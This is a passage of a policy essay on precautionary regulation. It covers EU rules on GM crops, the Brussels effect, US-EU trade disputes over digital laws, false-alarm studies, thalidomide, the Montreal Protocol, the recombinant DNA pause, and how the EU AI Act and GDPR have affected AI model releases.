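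Fears about health must have played a large part in Zambia's refusal, though critics of Europe often blame its rules. Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe accepted GM maize once it had been milled into flour, which nobody can plant. Milling would also have protected Zambia's farm exports, yet Zambia refused the flour too. The health fears may have come partly from Europe, but more through campaigners and newspapers than through trade.

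The same difficulty applies to Africa as a whole. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg attributes much of the continent's slow adoption of GM crops to European influence, including aid, campaign groups and trade. Several African governments did write strict laws with European advice and money. But other evidence suggests that trade with Europe was not decisive:

- South Africa has grown GM maize since the late 1990s while selling Europe large amounts of fruit and wine.
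- Burkina Faso adopted GM cotton in 2008 and gave it up a few years later because the fibres were too short, which lowered the price.
- Kenya banned GM food imports in 2012, soon after a French team reported tumours in rats that had eaten GM maize. The journal later retracted the paper.

Several countries, including Sudan and Ethiopia, allowed GM cotton before any GM food crop. Fear of losing European buyers could explain that order, since the EU requires no GM label on cotton cloth. But ordinary reluctance to eat GM food would produce the same order. Europe probably did influence African countries, but these cases don't show how much of the delay it caused, and they offer little support for blaming trade rules alone.

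### The Brussels effect

A strict market can also make products safer in other countries. The law requiring a common charger applied only in the EU, but in 2023 Apple gave its new iPhones a USB-C socket everywhere because making one phone for the whole world was simpler than making two.

The German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act* describes the "Brussels effect" as the idea that EU rules can set global standards. The law professor Anu Bradford, who coined the term, argues that companies apply the EU's rules to their products everywhere and that other governments copy its laws. Companies are most likely to apply the rules everywhere when the strict market is too valuable to leave and separate versions would be expensive. Food makers could sell GM products in America and non-GM ones in Europe quite cheaply, so Europe's labelling rules did little to change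 what Americans ate.

Displacement raises risk abroad, but the Brussels effect lowers it. Suppose a product causes 100 injuries a year, 20 of them in Europe, and a European rule requires a change that would halve injuries wherever it is made. If the maker changes only the European version, the rule prevents ten injuries a year. If it changes every version, the rule prevents 50, 40 of them outside Europe. The leakage rate is then −400%, because harm abroad falls four times as much as harm at home.

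The losses spread in the same way. If the suspected danger was never real, people everywhere lose the benefits the rule blocked. When gains and losses both grow fivefold, the minimum probability of harm that justifies the rule stays the same, but a mistake does five times the damage.

The strength of the Brussels effect for AI depends on what the rule covers. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a duty to test that model for dangerous abilities is hard to confine to Europe, while a notice telling users they are talking to a machine is easy to show only to Europeans. The developer can also keep a product out of Europe, in which case Europeans lose the product and other countries gain no safety. The German Marshall Fund thinks it remains to be seen how far the Brussels effect will work for digital rules.

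### American pressure on Europe's digital laws

The United States now complains about European technology rules much as it did about crop approvals. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Most of the US pressure since then has concerned two other laws. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms may favour their own services over competitors'. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and bans deceptive design.

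In July 2025 the two sides made a trade deal at Turnberry, Scotland, which capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the deal contained "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025).

The deal didn't end the argument. After the EU fined Google $3.5 billion in September 2025, Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). This law lets the president put tariffs on countries whose trade practices the US government judges unreasonable or discriminatory. In November, American officials demanded concessions on digital rules in exchange for relief for European steel and aluminium, according to Agence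 Europe's *Washington ties any opening on steel and aluminium trade to EU concessions*.

In December 2025, after the EU fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million, Greer's office threatened to retaliate with "every tool at its disposal". Fortune (2025) named Spotify and the delivery company DHL as European firms that might have to pay US fees. CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules* quotes a further warning that the United States would treat other countries the same way if they followed an "EU-style strategy". This warning works against the Brussels effect by giving other governments a reason not to copy European laws.

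The largest threat came in July 2026. Twenty-five American lawmakers asked Trump to start trade investigations into Europe's technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Two days later the EU fined Google another €890 million. Trump then announced an investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). In September the US Justice Department also backed X's attempt to have its fine annulled in the EU's General Court.

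AI rules have played a small part in these disputes. *US-EU trade tensions persist over digital taxes, other issues* (Dress, 2026) listed "newly proposed artificial intelligence rules" among the sources of tension in June 2026. But the AI Act had been in force for nearly two years by then, so the complaint was about newer proposals. No tariff that the United States has imposed or formally proposed is based on the AI Act.

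### Europe's response and the position in December 2026

The EU has refused to give up its right to regulate, but it has kept talking to the US. In December 2025 its trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, responded to US pressure by saying the bloc was "going to protect our tech sovereignty", according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. By April 2026 Greer was describing talks with the Commission about the Digital Markets Act as the first real ones on the subject, according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). The large Google fine came three months later, so the talks had not stopped enforcement.

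In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act. American pressure may have contributed, but many European companies had also asked for a delay, so the proposal isn't good evidence that tariff threats work.

The EU also carried out its side of the trade deal. The European Parliament approved it by 440 votes to 151 in June 2026, according to Stan's *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (2026). Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* describes the conditions Parliament attached. The EU's concessions expire in December 2029, and the EU can suspend them if the United States hasn't done its part by the end of 2026.

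That deadline is now weeks away. On 25 November Greer's office proposed new US tariffs on goods from 14 economies, including the EU. The proposal follows an investigation that began in March into whether these economies produce more factory goods than the market needs, so it isn't formally a response to digital rules. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) says the public can comment until 5 January 2027.

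Reports differ on the tariff European exporters would face. Financial News gives a rate of 15%, while Nilsson (2026), in *USA hotar EU-handeln igen*, says tariffs on the affected industries would rise from 15% to 20%, breaking the 2025 deal. The Commission rejects the charge of overproduction and has asked Washington to keep to the agreed ceiling, according to Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*. The Commission must report to Parliament on the deal by the end of the year, and Nilsson notes that it will have to admit that the United States has delivered only three-quarters of the promised relief on steel and aluminium.

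Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, argues that EU and US policies on AI governance and children's online safety are gradually moving closer despite the hostility between the two sides. Scott traces much of the distrust to Trump's attempt to take over Greenland in early 2026, which had nothing to do with technology.

### Whether a WTO case against AI rules would succeed

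A government that wanted to bring a case like the 2003 one against AI rules would first have to find a treaty that applies. Every finding against Europe in 2006 came under the SPS Agreement, which covers pests, diseases and contaminated food, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot. If the AI is part of a physical product, such as a medical scanner, the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade would apply. It forbids rules that restrict trade more than is necessary for a legitimate aim, but doesn't require a formal risk assessment. AI that people use over the internet would probably count as a service. The WTO's services agreement binds governments only in the sectors they agreed to open, and it has exceptions for public order, health and privacy.

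Delay could still be grounds for a challenge. Under the services agreement, a government that requires permission to supply a service it has agreed to open must decide on applications within a reasonable time. A challenger could make little use of this rule against the AI Act, because most developers don't need a regulator's permission before they release a product. A law that did require permission, such as the Hawaii bill that would have made developers prove their tools safe, would be easier to challenge if the regulator left applications undecided for years.

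The table gives a judgement on how several kinds of AI rule would fare. It assumes that one of these treaties applies.

| AI rule | Prospects if challenged |
|---|---|
| Developers must test models and document the results | Probably survives, if the duties are reasonable and apply equally to local firms |
| Regulators must approve products, and they decide on time | Probably survives, if the approval process isn't needlessly restrictive |
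| Regulators must approve products, but leave applications undecided for years | Vulnerable, as the GM moratorium was |
| One country bans a product that its own experts have judged safe | Vulnerable, unless it has another legitimate aim |
| A rule burdens foreign firms and spares similar local ones | Vulnerable |

Precautionary rules based on weak evidence would be harder to challenge for AI than they were for crops. The European governments lost in 2006 partly because scientific committees had already reviewed the crops and cleared them. Experts have not reached comparable agreement on the dangers of the most capable AI models, so a regulator could more easily argue that the evidence was still incomplete.

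The main American complaint about the Digital Markets Act is that it discriminates against American firms. *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers* (2025), by the technology trade group CCIA, reports that six of the seven firms under the act are American. This shows that the act falls mostly on them, but a law aimed at the largest platforms will mostly affect American companies because most of those platforms are American. To win a trade dispute, the United States would also have to identify similar European services that escape the rules. The discrimination argument is even weaker against the AI Act, which covers the French developer Mistral as well as its American competitors.

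The United States has little reason to bring a dispute to the WTO. The organisation's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so a government that loses can stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. Under Section 301, the United States decides for itself whether another country has behaved unfairly.

WTO disputes and tariff threats put pressure on different rules, which matters for safety. A WTO panel asks whether a government had a legitimate aim, treated foreigners fairly and decided in reasonable time, so a careful rule can pass. Tariff threats target whichever rules cost American companies the most, and a government may drop a rule that reduced risk as readily as one that didn't.

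## False alarms, and precautionary rules that did reduce harm

On present evidence, Europe's fear that GM food would make people ill was a false alarm. Critics of precaution treat the GM crop rules as typical and cite similar cases, such as saccharin and irradiated food. Defenders cite disasters that earlier action would have prevented, such as asbestos. Neither list shows how often precaution goes wrong, because each side chose its own examples.

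### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner checked the critics' examples. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner later published the full list in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

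A case had to meet two conditions to count as a false alarm. A regulator must have acted on a suspected risk, whether with a ban, a restriction or a label. Later evidence must also give at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk, which they took to mean a probability of at least 67%. A tally of their list gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Why it went there | Example |
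|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | A hazard existed, and people or nature came into contact with it | Acid rain |
| Jury still out | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People worried, but no regulator acted | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | The critic looked at one harm and ignored others | Nuclear power |
| Risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in bacon |
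| False alarm | 4 | Both conditions met | Saccharin |

One of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain that resembled the deadly one of 1918, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans got the vaccine before officials stopped the campaign over signs that it could cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came. In another false alarm, the US Department of Agriculture planned for extra maize in 1971 because it expected a fungus, Southern corn leaf blight, to ruin much of the harvest. The fungus returned but did far less damage than the year before.

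The other two false alarms concerned food. Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, so from 1977 American products containing it had to carry a warning. Scientists now generally agree that it does not cause bladder cancer in people. In 1968, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. A World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe in 1981, and the FDA began to allow more uses soon afterwards.

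Only the two food cases restricted a product, and one of those restrictions was a label. The flu campaign and the extra maize were precautions, but neither stopped anyone from doing anything. The review therefore found only two false alarms from precautionary regulation in the sense relevant here.

Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms over food did little damage because people had alternatives, such as other sweeteners and better hygiene. This is convincing for saccharin, but for irradiation it depends on whether food producers improved their hygiene, which Hansen and Tickner concede is unclear. They also cite an official American estimate that the benefits of irradiation would be 2.2 to 2.8 times its costs.

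They classed genetically modified organisms as "jury still out", along with the fear that Bt maize would harm monarch butterflies. They wrote before the National Academies' 2016 review, and the fear that GM food is unsafe to eat would now probably pass the 67% test. But the harm to wildlife in the British farm trials was a real risk, so no single category fits all the fears about GM crops.

### How the standard of proof changes the count

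Most of the 88 cases come from a few books by critics, so four out of 88 is the rate at which the critics' examples passed the test, not the false-alarm rate of precautionary regulation. The list leaves out any rule that blocked something harmless without critics noticing, and most rules that nobody complained about. A list of complaints can't establish Hansen and colleagues' conclusion that false alarms are not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle.

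Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected instead that the review counted uncertain risks as real. For example, to leave a margin of safety, regulators sometimes assume that children swallow contaminated soil. Cox says the review treated that assumption as evidence that the risk from dioxin was real, and treated statistical associations as proof of causation.

One case on the list seems to support him. In 1998 officials in Sydney told about three million people to boil their tap water after tests found parasites in it. Doctors detected no rise in illness, and later investigators doubted the tests. The review classifies the contamination as a real risk. Boiling the water may have protected people, so nobody can tell whether the alarm was true.

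The review also required more evidence to classify a case as a false alarm than as a real risk. A false alarm required high confidence that there was no harm, while a hazard and some exposure were enough for a real risk. The table, which excludes the 11 cases in which no regulator acted, shows how much the results depend on this difference.

| Assumption | False alarms | Share of 77 cases |
|---|---|---|
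| The review's own standard | 4 | 5% |
| Half the unresolved cases were harmless | 20 | 26% |
| All the unresolved cases were harmless | 36 | 47% |
| All of those, and a quarter of the "real" risks | 43 | 56% |

The higher figures are overestimates, because regulators also took no action in some of the unresolved cases. Still, the range is too wide for the count to give either side much support.

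A demanding test for harmlessness makes sense for a regulator who has to decide now, when a missed hazard would do far more harm than a false alarm. A National Academies report on environmental risk describes an argument by Page to that effect. But caution can be sensible even when the alarm turns out to be false, so someone judging past decisions can't count uncertain cases as successes just because caution was sensible at the time.

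The nitrite case shows that regulators can reduce a risk without banning its source. Nitrites prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning, but they can also form cancer-causing chemicals called nitrosamines. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture told bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the formation of nitrosamines. Inspectors tested the bacon and gave plants that failed a chance to correct their methods. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable nitrosamines, and people could still buy it.

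### Thalidomide and the American delay

The best-known success of precaution is the American response to thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Many women took it for morning sickness, but it damages the embryo in early pregnancy. About 5,000 babies in West Germany and 2,000 in Britain had missing or shortened limbs or other defects. The manufacturers withdrew it in both countries in late 1961.

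An American company, Richardson-Merrell, had applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide. Under a 1938 law, a drug could go on sale automatically unless the agency objected within 60 days, or 180 at most. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, judged the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the clock. She worried about reports of nerve damage; nobody yet knew that the drug caused birth defects. The application was still undecided when news of the birth defects came from West Germany, and the company withdrew it in March 1962.

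The delay did not uncover the hazard. It limited Americans' exposure until the harm to people in other countries revealed it.

Some Americans took the drug anyway, because companies could hand out unapproved drugs for "research" with almost no supervision. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that doctors received over 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of whom were reported as pregnant. Ten affected babies were born to women who got the drug this way.

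Full approval in the United States might have led to roughly 2,000 to 4,000 affected births for each year of sale, based on the rates in West Germany and Britain. West Germany, with about 55 million people, had about 1,250 affected births a year over the four years the drug was sold there. Britain, with 53 million people, had about 550 a year. The United States had 180 million people. Sales would have started slowly, but even a tenth of the lower estimate would have meant 200 affected births a year.

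Critics reply that the country was lucky. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA never rejected thalidomide and might well have approved it eventually. It quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who believed that even the stricter 1962 law would not have kept the drug out. Rats and mice, the usual test animals, mostly tolerate thalidomide, while some rabbits do not. Seidman also credits luck, along with Kelsey's unusual courage.

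That is a good reason not to expect the same result every time. But Kelsey could hold the drug back only because American law required approval before sale. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, note that Britain did not review drug safety before sale until 1963.

A cautious country can learn from less cautious ones, and the American delay on thalidomide worked partly because other countries did not wait. If every government had held the drug back and relied on tests in rats, the evidence of harm would have come later, perhaps from a trial.

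The FDA eventually approved thalidomide, in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Women who take it and could become pregnant have to use contraception and have regular pregnancy tests. These conditions control exposure to the drug, which is as hazardous as ever.

### What the 1962 drug law cost

The thalidomide scandal helped Congress pass a stricter drug law in October 1962. The law gave the FDA control over human trials, which closed the gap that had let 20,000 patients take thalidomide without FDA approval. Drugs also no longer gained approval automatically when the FDA's review deadline passed. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, but this requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

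The burden on companies grew quickly. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic ten years later.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the most influential estimate of the law's cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient no one had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

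To find out how many would have appeared without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962:

*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

Here *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *X* measures recent prescriptions, *P* measures recent spending on doctors, and *N* is the number of new drugs already introduced. Companies introduce more drugs when the market grows and fewer when they have already filled it. Peltzman then used the figures for later years to predict how many new drugs there would have been under the old law. The prediction was about 41 a year, 25 more than the actual number, and he attributed the whole gap to the 1962 law.

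Fewer new drugs would be a good result if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if salesmen had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned that the drugs did not work, but he found little sign of this. Seidman summarises his estimates as a saving of about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, against losses of $300–400 million from fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. Peltzman likened the net loss to a 5–10% tax on medicines.

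One reply was that the decline had started before the law. The number of new drugs fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The later fall to 16 was about 40% from that level, compared with about 60% from the earlier average. Peltzman's model accounts for the drop before 1962 and predicts a recovery, so the size of his estimate depends on the assumption that the recovery would have happened without the law.

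The model also leaves out anything that made drugs harder to discover or test. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s, and scientists were developing better and more expensive safety tests. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that after thalidomide, doctors and companies would have become more careful even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, where companies faced the same scientific problems and the same shock but lighter regulation until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The researchers attributed the entire British decline to causes other than regulation, and on that basis estimated that the 1962 law raised the average cost of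 a new American drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total increase.

This is better evidence than Peltzman's because it includes a country the law did not directly cover. The comparison probably understates the law's effect, since British companies also wanted to sell in America and had to meet the same requirements. So the law did make new drugs scarcer, but other causes probably contributed.

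William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the medicines available to patients in Britain and the United States. His team's update in the Cato Institute's *Rx* (1979) covered nine areas of medicine from 1962 to early 1979. Among new drugs that had become available in only one of the two countries, Britain had three to four times as many as the United States. Wardell judged that Britain had gained more from having useful drugs early than it had lost from side effects.

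At the 1973 hearing, where a senator pressed him to name a significant drug that Americans were missing, Peltzman mentioned practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain. The drug later damaged the eyes of many British patients, blinding some of them, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. In this case, the American delay prevented serious harm. That does not refute Wardell, who compared whole groups of drugs, but it shows the risk of judging a delay before the side effects are known.

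The FDA at first denied that Americans were missing any important drugs. Then its managers found that the agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, largely because one official could block them. They changed the process, and in 1974 the FDA admitted that some foreign drugs offered real advantages. Its commissioner complained that Congress had often held hearings about drugs the agency had approved, but never about its failure to approve one.

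The law therefore supports part of the critics' claim. It delayed or prevented useful drugs, and Peltzman thought it had brought no significant safety benefit by the early 1970s. But Seidman rightly calls that safety analysis highly speculative. Disasters like thalidomide are too rare for a decade of data to show whether a law prevents them. The agency has also moved faster when delay was obviously harmful. *Peltzman Revisited* found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

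### The Montreal Protocol

Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. These gases were a harder problem than drugs, because a country can protect its own patients from a drug without help, but CFCs released anywhere can destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields everyone from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how CFCs could damage the ozone layer.

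The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps. World production fell for a while, but other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s output was back near its earlier peak.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier, but researchers confirmed the role of CFCs only after the signing. As the evidence grew stronger, governments tightened the treaty, and richer countries agreed to stop nearly all CFC production by 1996.

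The negotiators expected factories to move to countries outside the treaty and wrote rules to prevent it. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990, and later had to stop selling to them. They also had to ban imports of goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A non-member that could prove it was following the same limits was exempt. A company that moved abroad to avoid the treaty would have lost most of its customers, and a country that refused to join would have lost its suppliers.

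Trade restrictions alone might have left poorer countries with expensive refrigerators or none. The treaty gave them ten more years to meet its limits, and in 1990 richer countries set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the treaty.

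Governments could also relax the rule where a ban would do harm. Many people with asthma used inhalers that contained CFCs, so the members exempted those inhalers while companies developed replacements.

The Montreal Protocol has ended about 99% of the production and use of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The replacement chemicals, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) they replaced warm it too, so the switch still helped, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce HFCs as well.

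Some people broke the ban on CFC-11. In May 2018 American government scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that someone seemed to be making the gas again, eight years after legal production should have ended. Sunlight high in the atmosphere breaks down roughly 2% of the gas each year, so researchers can calculate how quickly its concentration should fall. After 2012 the decline slowed by about half. The best explanation was around 13,000 extra tonnes of emissions a year, when governments were reporting almost no production.

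Wind patterns suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the cheating began.

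The extra emissions were about 4% of the 1980s peak of around 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. The factories must have made more than the extra amount that escaped, because foam holds most of its gas for years. Monitoring stations cover too little of the world for scientists to explain the rest of the increase. Even so, they noticed the violation without relying on the violators' own reports.

### The recombinant DNA pause

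In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those with DNA from animal viruses. They had no evidence of harm. The pause was voluntary, but scientists seem to have followed it.

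The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. They still advised against a few experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded.

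Evidence soon suggested that the guidelines were too strict. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, whatever genes scientists added. NIH researchers also tested the risk directly by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH loosened its guidelines at the start of 1979 and several times afterwards, until most experiments needed little or no special approval.

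Some work moved abroad in the meantime. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene needed the strictest type of laboratory, and travelled to one at Porton Down in England. The move did not raise the risk, because the safeguards there were equally strict. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. That same year Genentech, a Californian company, got bacteria to make human insulin, and avoided the strictest rules by using synthetic DNA. The FDA approved the product in 1982.

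The recombinant DNA rules probably prevented little or no harm, since the worst fears proved unfounded. In that respect they resemble the rules on GM food more than the Montreal Protocol. But the delay to useful work was short, and the NIH funded research into whether the danger was real, which are two ways to limit the damage from a false alarm.

### Why these rules worked better than the crop rules

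The table compares the four sets of rules.

| | US drug approval | Montreal Protocol | Recombinant DNA guidelines | EU rules on growing GM crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule targeted | Each drug's own effects | Chemicals that destroy ozone | The estimated danger of each experiment | The breeding technique |
| Foreign producers | Covered if they sold in America | Covered through trade limits, then membership | Not covered, though other countries wrote similar rules | Not covered |
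| Monitoring | Trial results and side-effect reports | Independent measurements of the air | Local safety committees and risk experiments | Required for approved crops, but farmers grew few |
| Relaxing the rule | Possible but sometimes slow | Members could grant exemptions | NIH revised the guidelines repeatedly | Legal, but votes deadlocked |

Drug approval and the Montreal Protocol both targeted a hazard in the product itself. A thalidomide tablet can damage an embryo wherever a company makes it, so keeping it out of American pharmacies reduced the risk to Americans. EU cultivation rules were much less closely tied to danger. They covered any plant bred with certain techniques, including Bt maize that could have reduced spraying, but exempted some herbicide-tolerant crops because breeders had used older methods.

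It matters most that rules cover foreign producers when harm crosses borders. Drug regulators could manage without covering them because they controlled what their own patients took. CFC rules had to cover them, and the American spray-can ban had shown how little a few countries could achieve alone. The EU applied its safety checks to imported GM food and feed, but it had no control over how farmers in Brazil or Iowa managed weeds.

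Through monitoring, regulators learned whether a rule was working and whether they still needed it. The results led to stricter action on CFC-11 and looser rules for recombinant DNA. Europe also had evidence about GM crops, including EFSA's opinions and the British farm trials, but favourable evidence rarely led to permission to grow them.

These features may not fully explain why the rules went well. CFCs had only a few large manufacturers, some of which expected to profit from selling the replacements. DuPont, the biggest, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The recombinant DNA pause affected a small group of scientists who mostly knew one another and did not yet have products to sell. These rules are also famous partly because they went well, so a fair test would have to include less successful rules with the same features.

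These cases most strongly support being able to relax a rule, because that limited the damage even when the alarm was false. Someone had to have the power to decide. The NIH could revise its own guidelines after taking advice, and the FDA's managers could change how their staff reviewed heart drugs. Europe could approve a GM crop for cultivation only with a qualified majority of governments or a Commission willing to act without one, and for most of the past 25 years it had neither.

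## What European law has done to the release of AI products

European law has held back AI much less than it held back GM crops. Most new models reach Europeans at the same time as Americans. When they don't, the usual reason is the GDPR, a privacy law that took effect more than four years before ChatGPT's release. The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act don't yet apply.

### Three laws with different aims

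The GDPR, the EU's 2018 privacy law, requires companies to have a legal ground to handle information about identifiable people, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the intrusion. Companies must also tell people how they use the information and let them object or ask for corrections. National privacy authorities enforce the law and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual sales. The law affects AI because developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, much of it about people who never agreed to that use.

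The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law. It requires the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, to open up to competitors, for example by giving other companies' software the same access to a phone's features as the platform's own software. Because the DMA targets unfair control of a market rather than danger to users, a delay it causes is poor evidence about safety rules, even though it also restricts companies in advance.

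The AI Act is the closest of the three to safety legislation. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- **High risk.** This level covers uses such as sorting job applications, marking exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery. Developers will have to assess the risks, document the system and make sure that people can oversee it.
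- **Limited risk.** Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, for instance, and label deepfakes.
- **Minimal risk.** Most AI systems, such as spam filters, have no new duties.

Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate duties to document their models and summarise their training data. Developers of the most powerful models also have safety duties.

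### The AI Act's timetable

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), before most of the high-risk duties had begun. The dates below come from that regulation and from *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026).

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of the bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
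| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Chatbot notices and labels for AI-generated content | August 2026 | Unchanged, but older systems got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
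| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations, which had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". The law scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the EU only gave itself more time and left its excessive demands on high-risk systems largely in place.

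Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, they can't have forced any product off the market yet, although a company might have stayed away because it expected them. The duties could also speed up some launches. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on sale when they begin is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that sells hiring software therefore has a reason to launch in Europe before the duties begin in December 2027. An earlier launch would bring any benefits forward, but the exempt systems would avoid the checks that the Act was meant to introduce.

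### How often models arrive late

The best count of delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by GovAI, a British research centre on AI policy. It covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, and compares their availability in the EU and Britain with their availability in the United States.

Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in Britain (about 26). GovAI counts 68 cases in total, so a model delayed or withheld in both markets evidently counts twice. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

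Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model available. British users never had to wait for the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. EU users waited 71 days to use Claude 3 Opus on Anthropic's website while it held the top rank, though software developers could build products with it from the first day.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, and three remain unexplained. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially to training on personal data. It affected images, audio and live video more than text, perhaps because people are easy to identify from their faces and voices.

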